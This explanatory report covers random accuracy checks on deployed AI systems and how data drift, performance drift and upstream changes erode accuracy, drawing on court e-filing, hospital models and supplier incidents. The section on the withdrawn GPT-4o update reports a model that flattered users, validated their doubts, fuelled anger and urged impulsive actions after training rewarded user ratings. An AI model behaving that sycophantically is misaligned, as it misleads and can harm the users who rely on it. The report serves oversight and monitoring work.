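# Random accuracy checks on deployed AI systems: data drift, performance drift and upstream changes

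## Why a proven AI system is still checked

Random accuracy checks test whether a deployed AI system still gets its cases right. At regular intervals, a person picks a small number of the system's recent cases at random, works out the right answer for each and compares it with the system's output. The method suits any organisation that handles many similar cases, such as a court that accepts filings or a benefits agency that reads claim forms.

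An AI system that did well in testing and early use can later lose accuracy without any visible fault. The software keeps running, every case still gets an answer, and the wrong answers look much like the right ones. The system therefore still needs checking after a year or two of good results, even though the need is less obvious than when it was new.

### How review shrinks

At first, staff usually check every output of an AI system, because nobody yet knows how good it is. *Guidance for implementing AI in courts*, from the US National Center for State Courts (NCSC), recommends starting with low-risk tasks and assuming that AI-generated content may contain errors. Once the system has a good record, the hours clerks spend confirming correct answers start to look like waste, and managers tend to cut the review to a portion of the cases, or to none.

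Texas automated a check on e-filings, the documents that lawyers and litigants submit to a court electronically. NCSC's *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025) describes the project, based on an interview with Casey Kennedy, director of information services for the Texas courts. Clerks could not accept filings fast enough to keep up with the volume, so the court brought in software from CSI, which Tyler Technologies has since acquired. The software combines AI with robotic process automation (programs that follow fixed business rules through a set sequence of steps) to verify that each filing meets the minimum standards for electronic filing.

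The court first used the software for a single case type, with an initial accuracy of about 60%. The court then added data from each clerk's office, staff reviewed the software's decisions and sent back corrections, and accuracy rose. As confidence grew, the court extended the software from lower-volume case types to busier ones. The software eventually became more accurate than the staff, who "spent less and less time reviewing the output".

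The court gained from this through shorter delays and less work for clerks, but the case is weak evidence of accuracy. The 2025 guide gives no final accuracy figure. A web version, NCSC's *Improving document processing with automation*, reports "almost 95%" and again describes this as better than human performance. Neither version gives the staff's accuracy, the number of filings compared, or the method for deciding which answers were right. Being more accurate than staff may also be a low standard. When Thomson Reuters, the information company, surveyed state courts for a 2026 report, respondents in every role ranked data entry as the most error-prone task in moving a case along. At 95% accuracy, one filing in twenty is still wrong, while the marketing copy in Tyler Technologies' *Automated Court Document Processing Solutions* advertises "zero mistakes".

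The guide is also unclear about how much human review continued in Texas. In one passage, a staff member still has to review the software's decision on a filing, and the time saving comes from the rest of the work. In another, review time shrinks as the technology improves. NCSC lists subscription fees and ordinary IT support as continuing costs, but not reviewers. Neither passage mentions a continuing random check. The court may still run one, but readers can't tell from the published case whether the 95% still holds.

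According to Brunette, in *Humanizing Justice*, employees of Palm Beach County, Florida, tested document-processing software on a few document types in 2018, trained it on hundreds of documents, and then audited every document it had organised. It was right 98% to 99% of the time, far better than the staff. The vendor, Tyler Technologies, reports in *On the Docket* that the county automates more than 50,000 documents a month and that people review about half. The South Dakota Unified Judicial System, in a slide presentation on AI in state courts, reports that no human ever reviews 42% of Palm Beach filings.

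So Palm Beach went from reviewing every document to reviewing roughly half. Neither source explains how the county chooses which half people review. If it chooses at random, 25,000 documents a month is far more than it needs to measure accuracy. If it chooses by document type, nobody checks some types at all, and errors in those could multiply until somebody outside the clerk's office complained.

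### What a check measures

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the system's output is right. To measure it, someone has to know the right answers. The right answer for a case is called its label, and it comes from a person's judgment or a later outcome. For an e-filing, the label is a clerk's verdict on whether the document meets the court's standards. For a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, the label is whether they do, which may take years to find out.

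Labels that people set are open to dispute, since two competent clerks can read the same filing differently. ICO's *Statistical accuracy*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, recommends that several reviewers label cases independently and then compare the cases on which they differ. (Reviewers can also come to trust a system too much, which is a separate weakness of human checks.)

A random check is human review of a case drawn by chance, with a known probability of selection. Targeted review is human review of cases that a person or rule picked because they look risky, unusual or uncertain. A clerk reviews a filing the same way in both, but the results mean different things.

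Suppose clerks check the 100 filings about which the software was least sure and find 20 errors. That 20% is not the software's overall error rate, because the clerks chose filings that were likely to contain errors. If they find 25 the next month, they cannot tell whether the software got worse or just got better at flagging doubtful cases. Now suppose they draw 100 filings at random from the whole month's intake and find two errors. They have corrected far fewer errors, but 2% is a fair estimate of the error rate across all of that month's filings, including those that looked ordinary. The estimate is rough because 100 filings is a small sample, and a larger sample would make it more precise.

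People often use "spot-check" without saying whether the items are chosen at random. Thomson Reuters, in an article on a risk framework for courts, distinguishes a "human in the loop", who takes an active part in each decision, from a "human on the loop", who monitors an automated process and intervenes when needed. Its example of a human on the loop is a clerk who monitors an established data-extraction process and spot-checks it for accuracy. NCSC's *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) reserves this lighter supervision for minimal-risk uses, such as retrieving data from routine filings for internal use. Neither description requires random selection, and a clerk who checked whichever filings caught the eye would have no sound basis for an accuracy figure.

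### What a good record is evidence of

An accuracy of 98% over a year is an average for the filings that arrived that year, under the rules, forms and scanners then in use. More checking makes the average more exact. If a court checks 10,000 filings and finds 200 errors, it can put the underlying error rate at 2%, give or take about 0.3 of a percentage point. With 100,000 filings and the same share of errors, the margin shrinks to about 0.1. The margin accounts only for chance in which filings happened to come in, so checking ten times as many of last year's filings gives a court no more protection if the filings, rules or scanners are different next year.

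The Texas case shows how closely accuracy depends on conditions. The product's accuracy rose from about 60% to almost 95%, and much of the gain came from learning on the filings of particular clerks' offices. The higher figure therefore applies to the software when used on those filings, and would be a poor guide to its accuracy in another state. The court was right to extend the software one case type at a time instead of assuming that success on one would carry over to the rest.

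The conditions in which a model works can change as much over time as they do from one place to another. *Evaluation and Monitoring*, a chapter on clinical AI, cites 2021 work by Finlayson and colleagues on how the COVID-19 pandemic affected a wide range of clinical models. The models had performed adequately when hospitals introduced them, and nobody had since introduced a fault. But the patients, treatments and documentation of care in 2020 differed from those in the training data.

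An assessment describes an AI system and its setting as they were at the time, so some guidance calls for a new one when either changes. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* (2026) lists events after which a vendor should immediately return for a new, full assessment. These include an update that changes the system's decision logic, use on new populations, and a shift in the relevant laws.

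A good record is still useful. If nothing relevant has changed, last year's accuracy is an excellent forecast of this year's, and every check takes a clerk's time. But it is hard to know that nothing has changed. NCSC advises courts to write contracts that require vendors to disclose planned model changes and let the court test them first. Vendors cannot, however, warn a court about other changes, such as a new kind of litigant or a law firm redesigning its templates.

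Three kinds of change can make an old record misleading:

- **Data drift** is a change in the mix of cases a system receives, compared with those it was built or tested on, as when a court that mostly received filings from lawyers begins to receive many from people who represent themselves.
- **Performance drift** is a fall in accuracy on familiar-looking inputs, because the right answer or the model itself has changed, as when a new rule makes last year's acceptable filing defective.
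- **An upstream change** is a change in a form, scanner, database, prompt or other step that prepares the system's input, as when a new scanner produces fainter images of the same documents.

Published lists overlap with this one, though the terms vary. The closest is from IBM. *What is model drift?* (Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker, 2024) names concept drift, data drift and upstream data change. Concept drift is a change in the relation between an input and its right answer. It is one cause of performance drift, which also includes cases where the model has changed but the right answer has not. Its examples of upstream change are switches of unit, such as a temperature feed that moves from Fahrenheit to Celsius, which changes the numbers without any change in the weather.

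Guidance for courts usually gives some of the reasons to keep checking a proven AI system. NCSC's webinar *Understanding data models & model drift in the courts* treats data drift and concept drift as the causes of "model drift", a common name for any loss of accuracy over time. The NCSC document on generative AI calls for continuing evaluation to catch "performance degradation or data drift", and compares it to the continuing education that lawyers need to stay proficient. Siva Appavoo, who manages IT programmes for the New Jersey courts, told Thomson Reuters that the complexity comes after a system goes live, when staff must keep checking that the data and the model are not drifting and that the business context has not changed.

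### An invented court

An invented court system will serve as the running example. It receives 10,000 filings a month and uses AI software to decide which of them meet its filing standards. When the court approved the software for routine use, it was 98% accurate, so about 9,800 filings a month came out right and about 200 came out wrong. The court no longer checks every filing. Instead, clerks check 200 filings a month, drawn at random from the full 10,000. (That the number of errors and the number of checks are both 200 is a coincidence of round figures.)

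Each filing therefore has a one-in-fifty chance of being checked. While accuracy stays at 98%, the clerks should find about four errors a month, though chance alone will often make it two or six. If accuracy fell to 95%, the court would be mishandling about 500 filings a month instead of 200, and the clerks should find about ten errors. Without the sample, the manager could miss the change, because the system would still process all 10,000 filings.

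The court's managers have to decide what to do with those 200 checks, and they could take one of three views. The first is that the checks should continue for as long as the software is in use, because only fresh labels on randomly chosen filings measure accuracy across the whole intake. The second is that the court should rely on automatic monitoring, which tracks inputs, outputs or estimated quality without a human label for each case and can cover all 10,000 filings instead of 200. The third is that clerks should focus on the filings where an error is most likely or would do the most harm, or do fewer checks as the good record lengthens. A court could combine these approaches, and many of their advocates would want it to, but they disagree about whether the number of random checks can ever safely fall to zero.

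## Data drift, when the incoming cases change

The hypothetical court's software could become less accurate because people start sending different kinds of filings, even if the software and the filing rules stay the same.

### What changes and what stays fixed

Statisticians write X for a system's input and Y for the right answer. For the court, X is a filing and Y is "accept" or "reject". P(X) is the distribution of inputs, or how often each kind of filing arrives. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, describes how the right answer depends on the input. Here, it is how likely a filing with certain features is to merit acceptance. Data drift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed. For example, more people may file without a lawyer, while an unsigned filing remains as defective as it was last year.

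Accuracy can fall even when the relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(Y|X), stays the same, because the software has learned only an approximation of it. The approximation tends to be good for filings that were common in the training data and poor for rare ones. If the software were equally accurate on every kind of filing, a change in the mix of filings would not affect its overall accuracy.

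*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review by an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, calls a change in P(X) "covariate drift". It also counts a change in P(Y), the overall share of each right answer, as data drift. The two changes often occur together. For example, filings from people without lawyers may well be defective more often, so if they made up a larger share of all filings, the share of rejections would rise too.

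Definitions in guidance for operators can be looser. *MLPERF06-BP03 Evaluate data drift*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, defines data drift as a change over time in the statistical properties of a model's inputs, whether or not P(Y|X), the relationship between inputs and right answers, stays the same. This definition is practical because an operator can detect a change in the inputs from the inputs alone, whereas checking P(Y|X) requires someone to label cases.

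### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

Some changes happen overnight. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a city hospital that buys a group of rural clinics and has a different mix of patients from then on. Another sudden change occurs when a celebrity announces a diagnosis and people with few or no symptoms come in to be tested. Other changes are so slow that no single month looks unusual, as when a district's population ages.

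Some changes in incoming cases are seasonal. Influenza peaks in winter, so a hospital model meets a different mix of patients in January than in July. If an organisation tested the model over one summer, it has no record of the model's accuracy on winter cases. A fall in accuracy in January may also reverse by April without any fix, so the fair comparison for January's results is the previous January. A model can also rely too heavily on seasonal patterns. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza in the US, missed the H1N1 pandemic entirely for this reason, according to Finlayson and colleagues in their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*.

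The speed of a change affects how soon anyone notices it. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) designed their experiments expecting sudden changes to be easier to detect than gradual ones, and lasting changes easier than those that soon reverse.

A change in the mix of familiar cases is different from the arrival of a new kind of case. The paper's example is a classifier that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. It will get every picture of a rabbit wrong, because "rabbit" is not among its possible answers. In the experiments, a model trained on nine of the ten handwritten digits was then shown the tenth. Courts have an easier problem, since even an unfamiliar form must be either accepted or rejected, and the software may happen to choose correctly. But the court has no record of how often the software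 is right about that kind of form. When only the mix of familiar filings changes, the court can calculate the effect in advance, provided it knows the software's accuracy for each kind.

### The scanned filings

Suppose that 1,000 of the court's 10,000 monthly filings are scans of paper documents and the other 9,000 are digital originals. The software is right on 89% of the scans and 99% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

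0.10 × 89% + 0.90 × 99% = 98%

Now more people without lawyers begin to file on paper. Clerks scan the documents on the same machine as before, the total stays at 10,000, and scans rise to 30% of it:

0.30 × 89% + 0.70 × 99% = 96%

Errors have doubled from 200 to 400 a month, although the software is exactly as accurate as before on both scans and digital originals. If an engineer reran the court's approval test on the same old filings, the result would be 98% again.

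Data drift can also raise accuracy. If law firms stop using paper and scans fall to 5% of filings, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 98.5%.

| Scanned filings a month | Errors on scans | Errors on other filings | Total errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 110 | 90 | 200 | 98% |
| 3,000 (30%) | 330 | 70 | 400 | 96% |
| 500 (5%) | 55 | 95 | 150 | 98.5% |

Accuracy falls by one percentage point for each ten-point rise in the share of scans, and rises by one point for each ten-point fall. A shift of any size between two kinds of filing that the software handles equally well would not change accuracy. So evidence that the inputs have changed does not by itself show harm. In an extreme demonstration in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal representation of chest X-rays without changing the model's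 outputs, and a monitor of that representation raised an alarm every time.

A shift toward easier cases can also hide a drop in accuracy. If scans disappeared while accuracy on digital originals fell from 99% to 98%, the court's overall figure would still be 98%. Its managers would see no change, although the software had become twice as likely to mishandle a digital original.

The calculation assumes that the new scans resemble the old ones. If the new paper filers write by hand and the earlier ones typed, accuracy on scans would probably drop below 89%, and the court's overall accuracy would fall below 96%.

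Because the court draws its monthly check of 200 filings at random, the sample would reflect the new mix without anyone planning for it. It would include about 60 scans instead of 20, and the clerks should find about eight errors instead of four. If a manager had instead fixed the sample at 20 scans and 180 other filings, to match the mix at the time of approval, the clerks would still find about four errors a month and the court would still report 98% accuracy.

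*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same problem with an invented hospital. The hospital's patients are 90% male, and it will not use an alerting system if more than 10% of the alerts are false. Each month it checks 90 male and 10 female cases. Seven of the male alerts and two of the female ones are false, so the system passes, with 9% false alerts. If the population then changes to 90% female, the fixed sample still gives 9%, but the true share is about 19%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23%, which are ratios of false alerts to correct ones.) The hospital could correct this by drawing the sample from all current cases, or by keeping the quotas and reweighting the results by the current mix.

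### The sepsis alert of 2020

A well-known case comes from the University of Michigan's hospital, which used a model from the health-record software company Epic Systems to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported that the model was producing too many alerts, and the hospital switched it off.

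*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. It compared the three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. Patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts a day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

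Part of that rise could have happened without any new kind of patient, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier people from the wards. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have given a rate of 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker, or whom the model scored as sicker, than those a month earlier.

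The nurses could not tell from the volume of alerts whether the model had become less accurate, and Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy. A good sepsis model should produce more alerts if more patients have sepsis. A count of alerts would also not reveal patients with sepsis whom the model had missed.

This well-known case is also not a pure example of data drift. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that retired the model, blame the spurious alerts on changes in patients' demographic characteristics, which is a change in P(X). But they also write that the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis had changed, which is a change in P(Y|X). Both can be true because P(X) covers only the input the system receives. If nothing in the input marks a patient as having COVID-19, an influx of such patients appears in the data as familiar fevers with a different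 relationship to bacterial sepsis. When the mix of cases changes in a way the input doesn't record, the change shows up as concept drift.

### Chest X-rays in Ontario

Kore and colleagues studied the same pandemic using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They ran a model built to detect 14 findings and tracked its AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with a condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

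From March 2020, many more images showed the hazy patches typical of COVID-19, which had previously been uncommon, and fewer people came in with other diseases. Radiologists could clearly see both changes. The model's average AUROC stayed almost the same through the first wave, but software that compared recent images and outputs with earlier ones signaled a change after a delay.

This drift may have been harmless, like a shift between two kinds of filing that the court's software handles equally well, but the study can't settle that. The 14 findings were fixed in advance, and a good average across them doesn't show how well the system handles a new disease that isn't on the list. The labels also came from software that processed the radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have changed how radiologists wrote those reports.

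When the researchers simulated drift by adding extra patients from one hospital site, the scores averaged over all findings changed by less than 3%, but the scores for single findings were more sensitive. The court could likewise report accuracy on scans and digital originals separately as well as together, although 20 scans a month are too few to conclude much about scans.

### Six years in an Australian emergency department

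A longer, recent record comes from a hospital in Perth. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict from triage information which patients the hospital would admit. They then froze the model and tested it quarter by quarter on the 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

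The inputs drifted a long way, but accuracy rose from 81.4% on the 2016–2017 visits to an average of 83.0% on the later ones. The mix of complaints that patients came in with shifted by more than the usual threshold for a large change in 23 of the 24 quarters. People also returned to the department more often, and the average patient was 1.7 years older by the end.

The model's forecasts would still have become less useful to the hospital's bed managers. The researchers forecast the beds needed each day by adding up every patient's predicted probability of admission, and the average daily error grew from almost nothing to 7.4 beds. By the study's counts, the department admitted roughly 60 patients a day. The starting error is misleadingly low because it covers the years that supplied the training data, but the error also varied widely afterwards, from about half a bed a day in the best quarter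 to 13 in the worst.

Accuracy can stay the same while the bed forecast gets worse, because accuracy depends only on which side of a cut-off each prediction falls. If the cut-off is 50% and a patient's true chance of admission is 60%, a prediction of 75% gives the same yes-or-no answer as a prediction of 60%, but it raises the forecast by 0.15 of a bed. Small errors in the same direction add up over 200 patients a day. Statisticians call the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies calibration. An organisation that plans staff or beds from the probabilities has to check calibration as well as accuracy, though this is unnecessary if it uses only the yes-or-no answers.

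The study was a simulation on old records, so no nurse or bed manager used the model or could have noticed a problem. It also doesn't separate the effect of changes in patients from the effect of changes in doctors' admission decisions, and those decisions may explain some of the forecast error. Retraining the model every three or six months on all the data so far reduced the error to between 4 and 4.5 beds a day, but did not stop it from growing.

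### How much of the loss comes from new cases

Accuracy can fall sharply when a system is used on a new population. Finlayson and colleagues cite an AI system for diagnosing cataracts that was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial across several Chinese hospitals. They also cite a model of rheumatoid arthritis whose AUROC fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public one. In both comparisons the setting changed as well as the patients, and perhaps the equipment and record-keeping too, so the figures probably overstate the effect of a change in patients alone.

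Within a single organisation, changes in the incoming cases may matter less than their prominence in the guidance suggests. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models. All four got worse. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.78 for one that predicts which patients will deteriorate, and from 0.86 to 0.79 for one based on scans. The decline in calibration had only a weak and inconsistent association with changes in patient demographics, but a much stronger one with missing inputs.

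The study has a single author, anonymises the systems it covers, and reports associations, not causes. Its broad demographic categories could also miss a change in how ill the patients were. Still, it gives the court a reason to keep looking for other causes after finding that its filings have changed. A rise in scans from 10% to 30% of filings accounts for a fall in accuracy from 98% to 96%. If the clerks' checks gave strong evidence that accuracy had fallen to 94%, the rise in scans would explain only half of the loss.

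## Performance drift, when accuracy falls on familiar inputs

Performance drift is the least settled of the three terms. Some documents use it for any measured fall in accuracy, whatever the cause. In that sense, performance drift is a result of data drift and upstream changes, so listing all three side by side counts the same loss twice.

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), a discussion document on medical devices from the US Food and Drug Administration, uses the term in this broad way and treats data drift, concept drift and model drift as names for the same changes. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers, describe "model performance decay" as a gradual decline, often caused by data drift, that concept drift can make worse. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*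 (2025) sorts the data-related causes of decline into concept drift and covariate shift, another name for data drift. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, call the field's common terminology "nascent".

A separate category is still useful because accuracy can fall while charts of the inputs show no change. In the example of the scanned filings, data drift changed only the share of each kind of filing. Performance drift, in the narrower sense, lowers the accuracy within a kind, either because the labels have changed (concept drift) or because the model has. Data drift and concept drift alone don't cover the case where a supplier replaces its model overnight while the filings and the rules stay the same.

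### When the right answer changes

In his letter *Developing AI Products Part 5*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng illustrates concept drift with a model that predicts house prices from floor area. After some years of inflation, a house of the same size sells for more, so the model's estimate is too low.

Suppose the invented court has always exempted one type of filing from a fee. It receives 200 otherwise sound filings of this type each month, 2% of its intake. On 1 July a new rule ends the exemption. Most filers haven't heard about the rule, so they keep sending the same filings without payment. The software still accepts these filings, which is now incorrect.

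Before the change, the software was right on 98% of these 200 filings, or 196. The new rule turns those 196 right answers into errors, and turns the 4 filings that the software had wrongly rejected into right answers. It makes no difference to the other 9,800 filings, on which the software still makes 196 errors. The new accuracy is:

0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 2% = 96.1%

Errors have almost doubled, from 200 to 392 a month, although the inputs are identical. The software's outputs are also identical, including the share of filings it accepts, so monitoring methods that use no labels miss concept drift.

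In their random check of 200 filings, the clerks should find about eight errors instead of four. They would also expect about eight if scans had risen to 30% of the intake, so they have to read the errors to tell which of the two has happened. After the fee rule, about half of the errors would be unpaid filings of a single type.

This works only if the clerks apply the new rule. If they label from habit, they will agree with the software and the court will keep reporting 98%. Stored test cases have the same weakness. If an engineer reran the court's approval test in July with the old labels, the outdated software would still score 98%. If the supplier then corrected the software, its corrections would count as errors under the old labels, and the score would drop to about 96%.

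The accuracy loss may also shrink while the software still applies the old rule. As filers hear about the new rule, they start to pay, and accepting their filings becomes correct again. Once half of them pay, errors fall to about 296 a month.

A court knows the date of a new fee rule in advance, so it can relabel the affected test cases and have the software changed before 1 July. Ng classes such cases separately, as "changing requirements". In his example, a system flags construction workers who spend more than five seconds in a dangerous area without a hard hat, and then a new safety requirement cuts the limit to three seconds. The distinction matters for prevention because somebody in the organisation decided on the change and could have warned the people who run the software. A clerk who labels a random sample by the current rules will catch the error in either case.

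Fraud patterns change without such notice. Suppose a bank's customers often buy small gift cards online, and the bank's model correctly approves these purchases. If thieves start testing stolen card numbers in the same way, some purchases that look just like last year's will be fraudulent. The model itself can contribute to this change, because thieves abandon the methods it blocks and look for one it doesn't. Holdsworth and colleagues describe spammers adapting to spam filters in the same way, and expect a filter that never changes to become useless soon.

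Changes in professional practice are harder to date. If doctors gradually start to send home patients they would once have admitted, as may have happened in Perth, the right answers change for a model that predicts admissions, though there may never have been a decision to announce. Labels that depend on outcomes also reflect such changes late. If a lender waits two years to learn whether borrowers repaid, its accuracy check reflects the economy of two years ago.

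### How often frozen models get worse

Tests of a frozen model on later data, like the one in Perth, measure the combined effect of data drift and concept drift. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known result of this kind. It covers four standard types of model, trained separately on each of 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, and tracks how each model's error changed with the time since training. Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset.

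Some models got worse gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. Abrupt failure is more dangerous for an organisation that cuts its checks after a good first year.

The 91% is a share of model-dataset pairs in a simulation, not of deployed AI systems, and nobody retrained or adjusted the models as an operator might. Models trained on the same dataset were also exposed to the same changes over time, four to a dataset, so the 128 pairs provide less evidence than 128 separate systems would. The percentage measures how many pairs declined, not by how much, and a small rise in error may not matter to the user. The study also predates the wide use of large language models, and its 91% does not separate changes in the inputs from changes in the right answers.

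Other studies of frozen models had mixed results. Kopanitsa's four healthcare systems all got worse, while the Perth model's accuracy rose. Together, these studies give managers good reason to expect some decline in a model that nobody updates, but no basis for predicting when it will happen or how large it will be.

### When the model changes

Many organisations use a model that runs on a supplier's servers, sending each case over the internet and receiving an answer. The supplier can retrain the model, replace it or change its settings, and the servers can develop faults. Any of these can lower accuracy even when the customer's cases and the right answers stay the same.

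An outright failure is easy to notice because the customer's software receives an error message. *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, a 2026 post on the Tech Trenches engineering blog, points out that when only the quality drops, the software logs a success.

An organisation can cause the same trouble by retraining its own model. If most of the new corrections come from one clerk's office, the model may learn that office's habits and make more errors on filings from other offices.

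Establishing that a model has changed requires comparing its error rates over a large number of questions. Rao and colleagues point out that AI outputs typically vary even when the input is the same. If a language model gets a question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, that may be ordinary variation.

An early comparison of this kind shows how much the result depends on the scoring. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind OpenAI's chatbot. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

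Every number in that test was prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor also tested composite numbers and found that the March model called almost every number prime, while the June model called almost every number composite. They argued that GPT-4's usual answer had changed and that it had never been good at the task. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their test and still reported that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

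The paper also reported that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the June model had started to put formatting marks around its code, and that the scoring counted these answers as failures without testing whether the code was correct. That is a fair objection to calling the model worse at programming. But the update would still have broken a customer's software if it ran the code exactly as it arrived, even on requests that had worked in March.

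### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is a supplier's unusually detailed account of a fall in quality. Between August and early September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's servers intermittently made its Claude models' answers worse.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September |
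| Stray characters and obvious code errors appeared in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | By 2 September |
| The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September, and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault sent requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers unintentionally made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. After one misdirected request, a user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some customers had repeated trouble while others had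 none.

The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was the hardest to find. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and then drawing one. Anthropic's servers did parts of this calculation at different levels of numerical precision. The parts could give different results for which word was most probable, and the best candidate was sometimes dropped. Engineers had installed a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had removed the cause, and took the workaround out. The workaround had been hiding another bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. This bug appeared only under certain conditions, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

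Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed the problem. The tests did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake, and the company had relied too heavily on tests with noisy results. Engineers could not easily examine the bad answers because privacy rules limited their access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random decline. Anthropic's first remedy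 was a set of tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

The court's random check would probably have missed the first fault in its early weeks too. If the fault had affected 0.8% of the court's filings, or 80 a month, and made the software wrong on all of them, accuracy would have fallen from 98% to 97.2%. The clerks would have found five or six errors in their 200 filings instead of four. If 16% of filings had been affected for a whole month, again with every answer wrong, they would have found about 35. Both error counts are upper limits, because many misdirected requests presumably still got a good answer. Anthropic gives the shares of requests affected but no measure of how far accuracy fell.

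The share of misdirected requests also depended on where a customer bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two courts using the same model could have had quite different results in the same week.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 a deliberate update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, worse. OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy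 in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision.

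OpenAI published no accuracy figures, so the case is evidence of a change in behaviour on familiar questions, but not of a measured fall in accuracy. It also shows why user satisfaction is a poor substitute for labels. If the court judged its software by filers' ratings, an update that accepted every document would look like an improvement, because people who file defective documents are pleased when they are accepted.

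OpenAI had expected the update to make only a subtle change and did not announce it in advance. It was one of five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so a customer who had tested the product only once, in May 2024, would have been relying on a result from several versions earlier.

### Claude Code in 2026

A year later Anthropic had a second episode, this time in Claude Code and two related products. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes. The changes did not affect customers who reached the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

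In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately traded some quality for speed by lowering the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. Long reasoning sometimes made the product appear frozen, and Anthropic's own tests had shown that the lower setting gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April after users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. The company writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. The model was the same, but customers who kept the default got answers based on less reasoning for 34 days.

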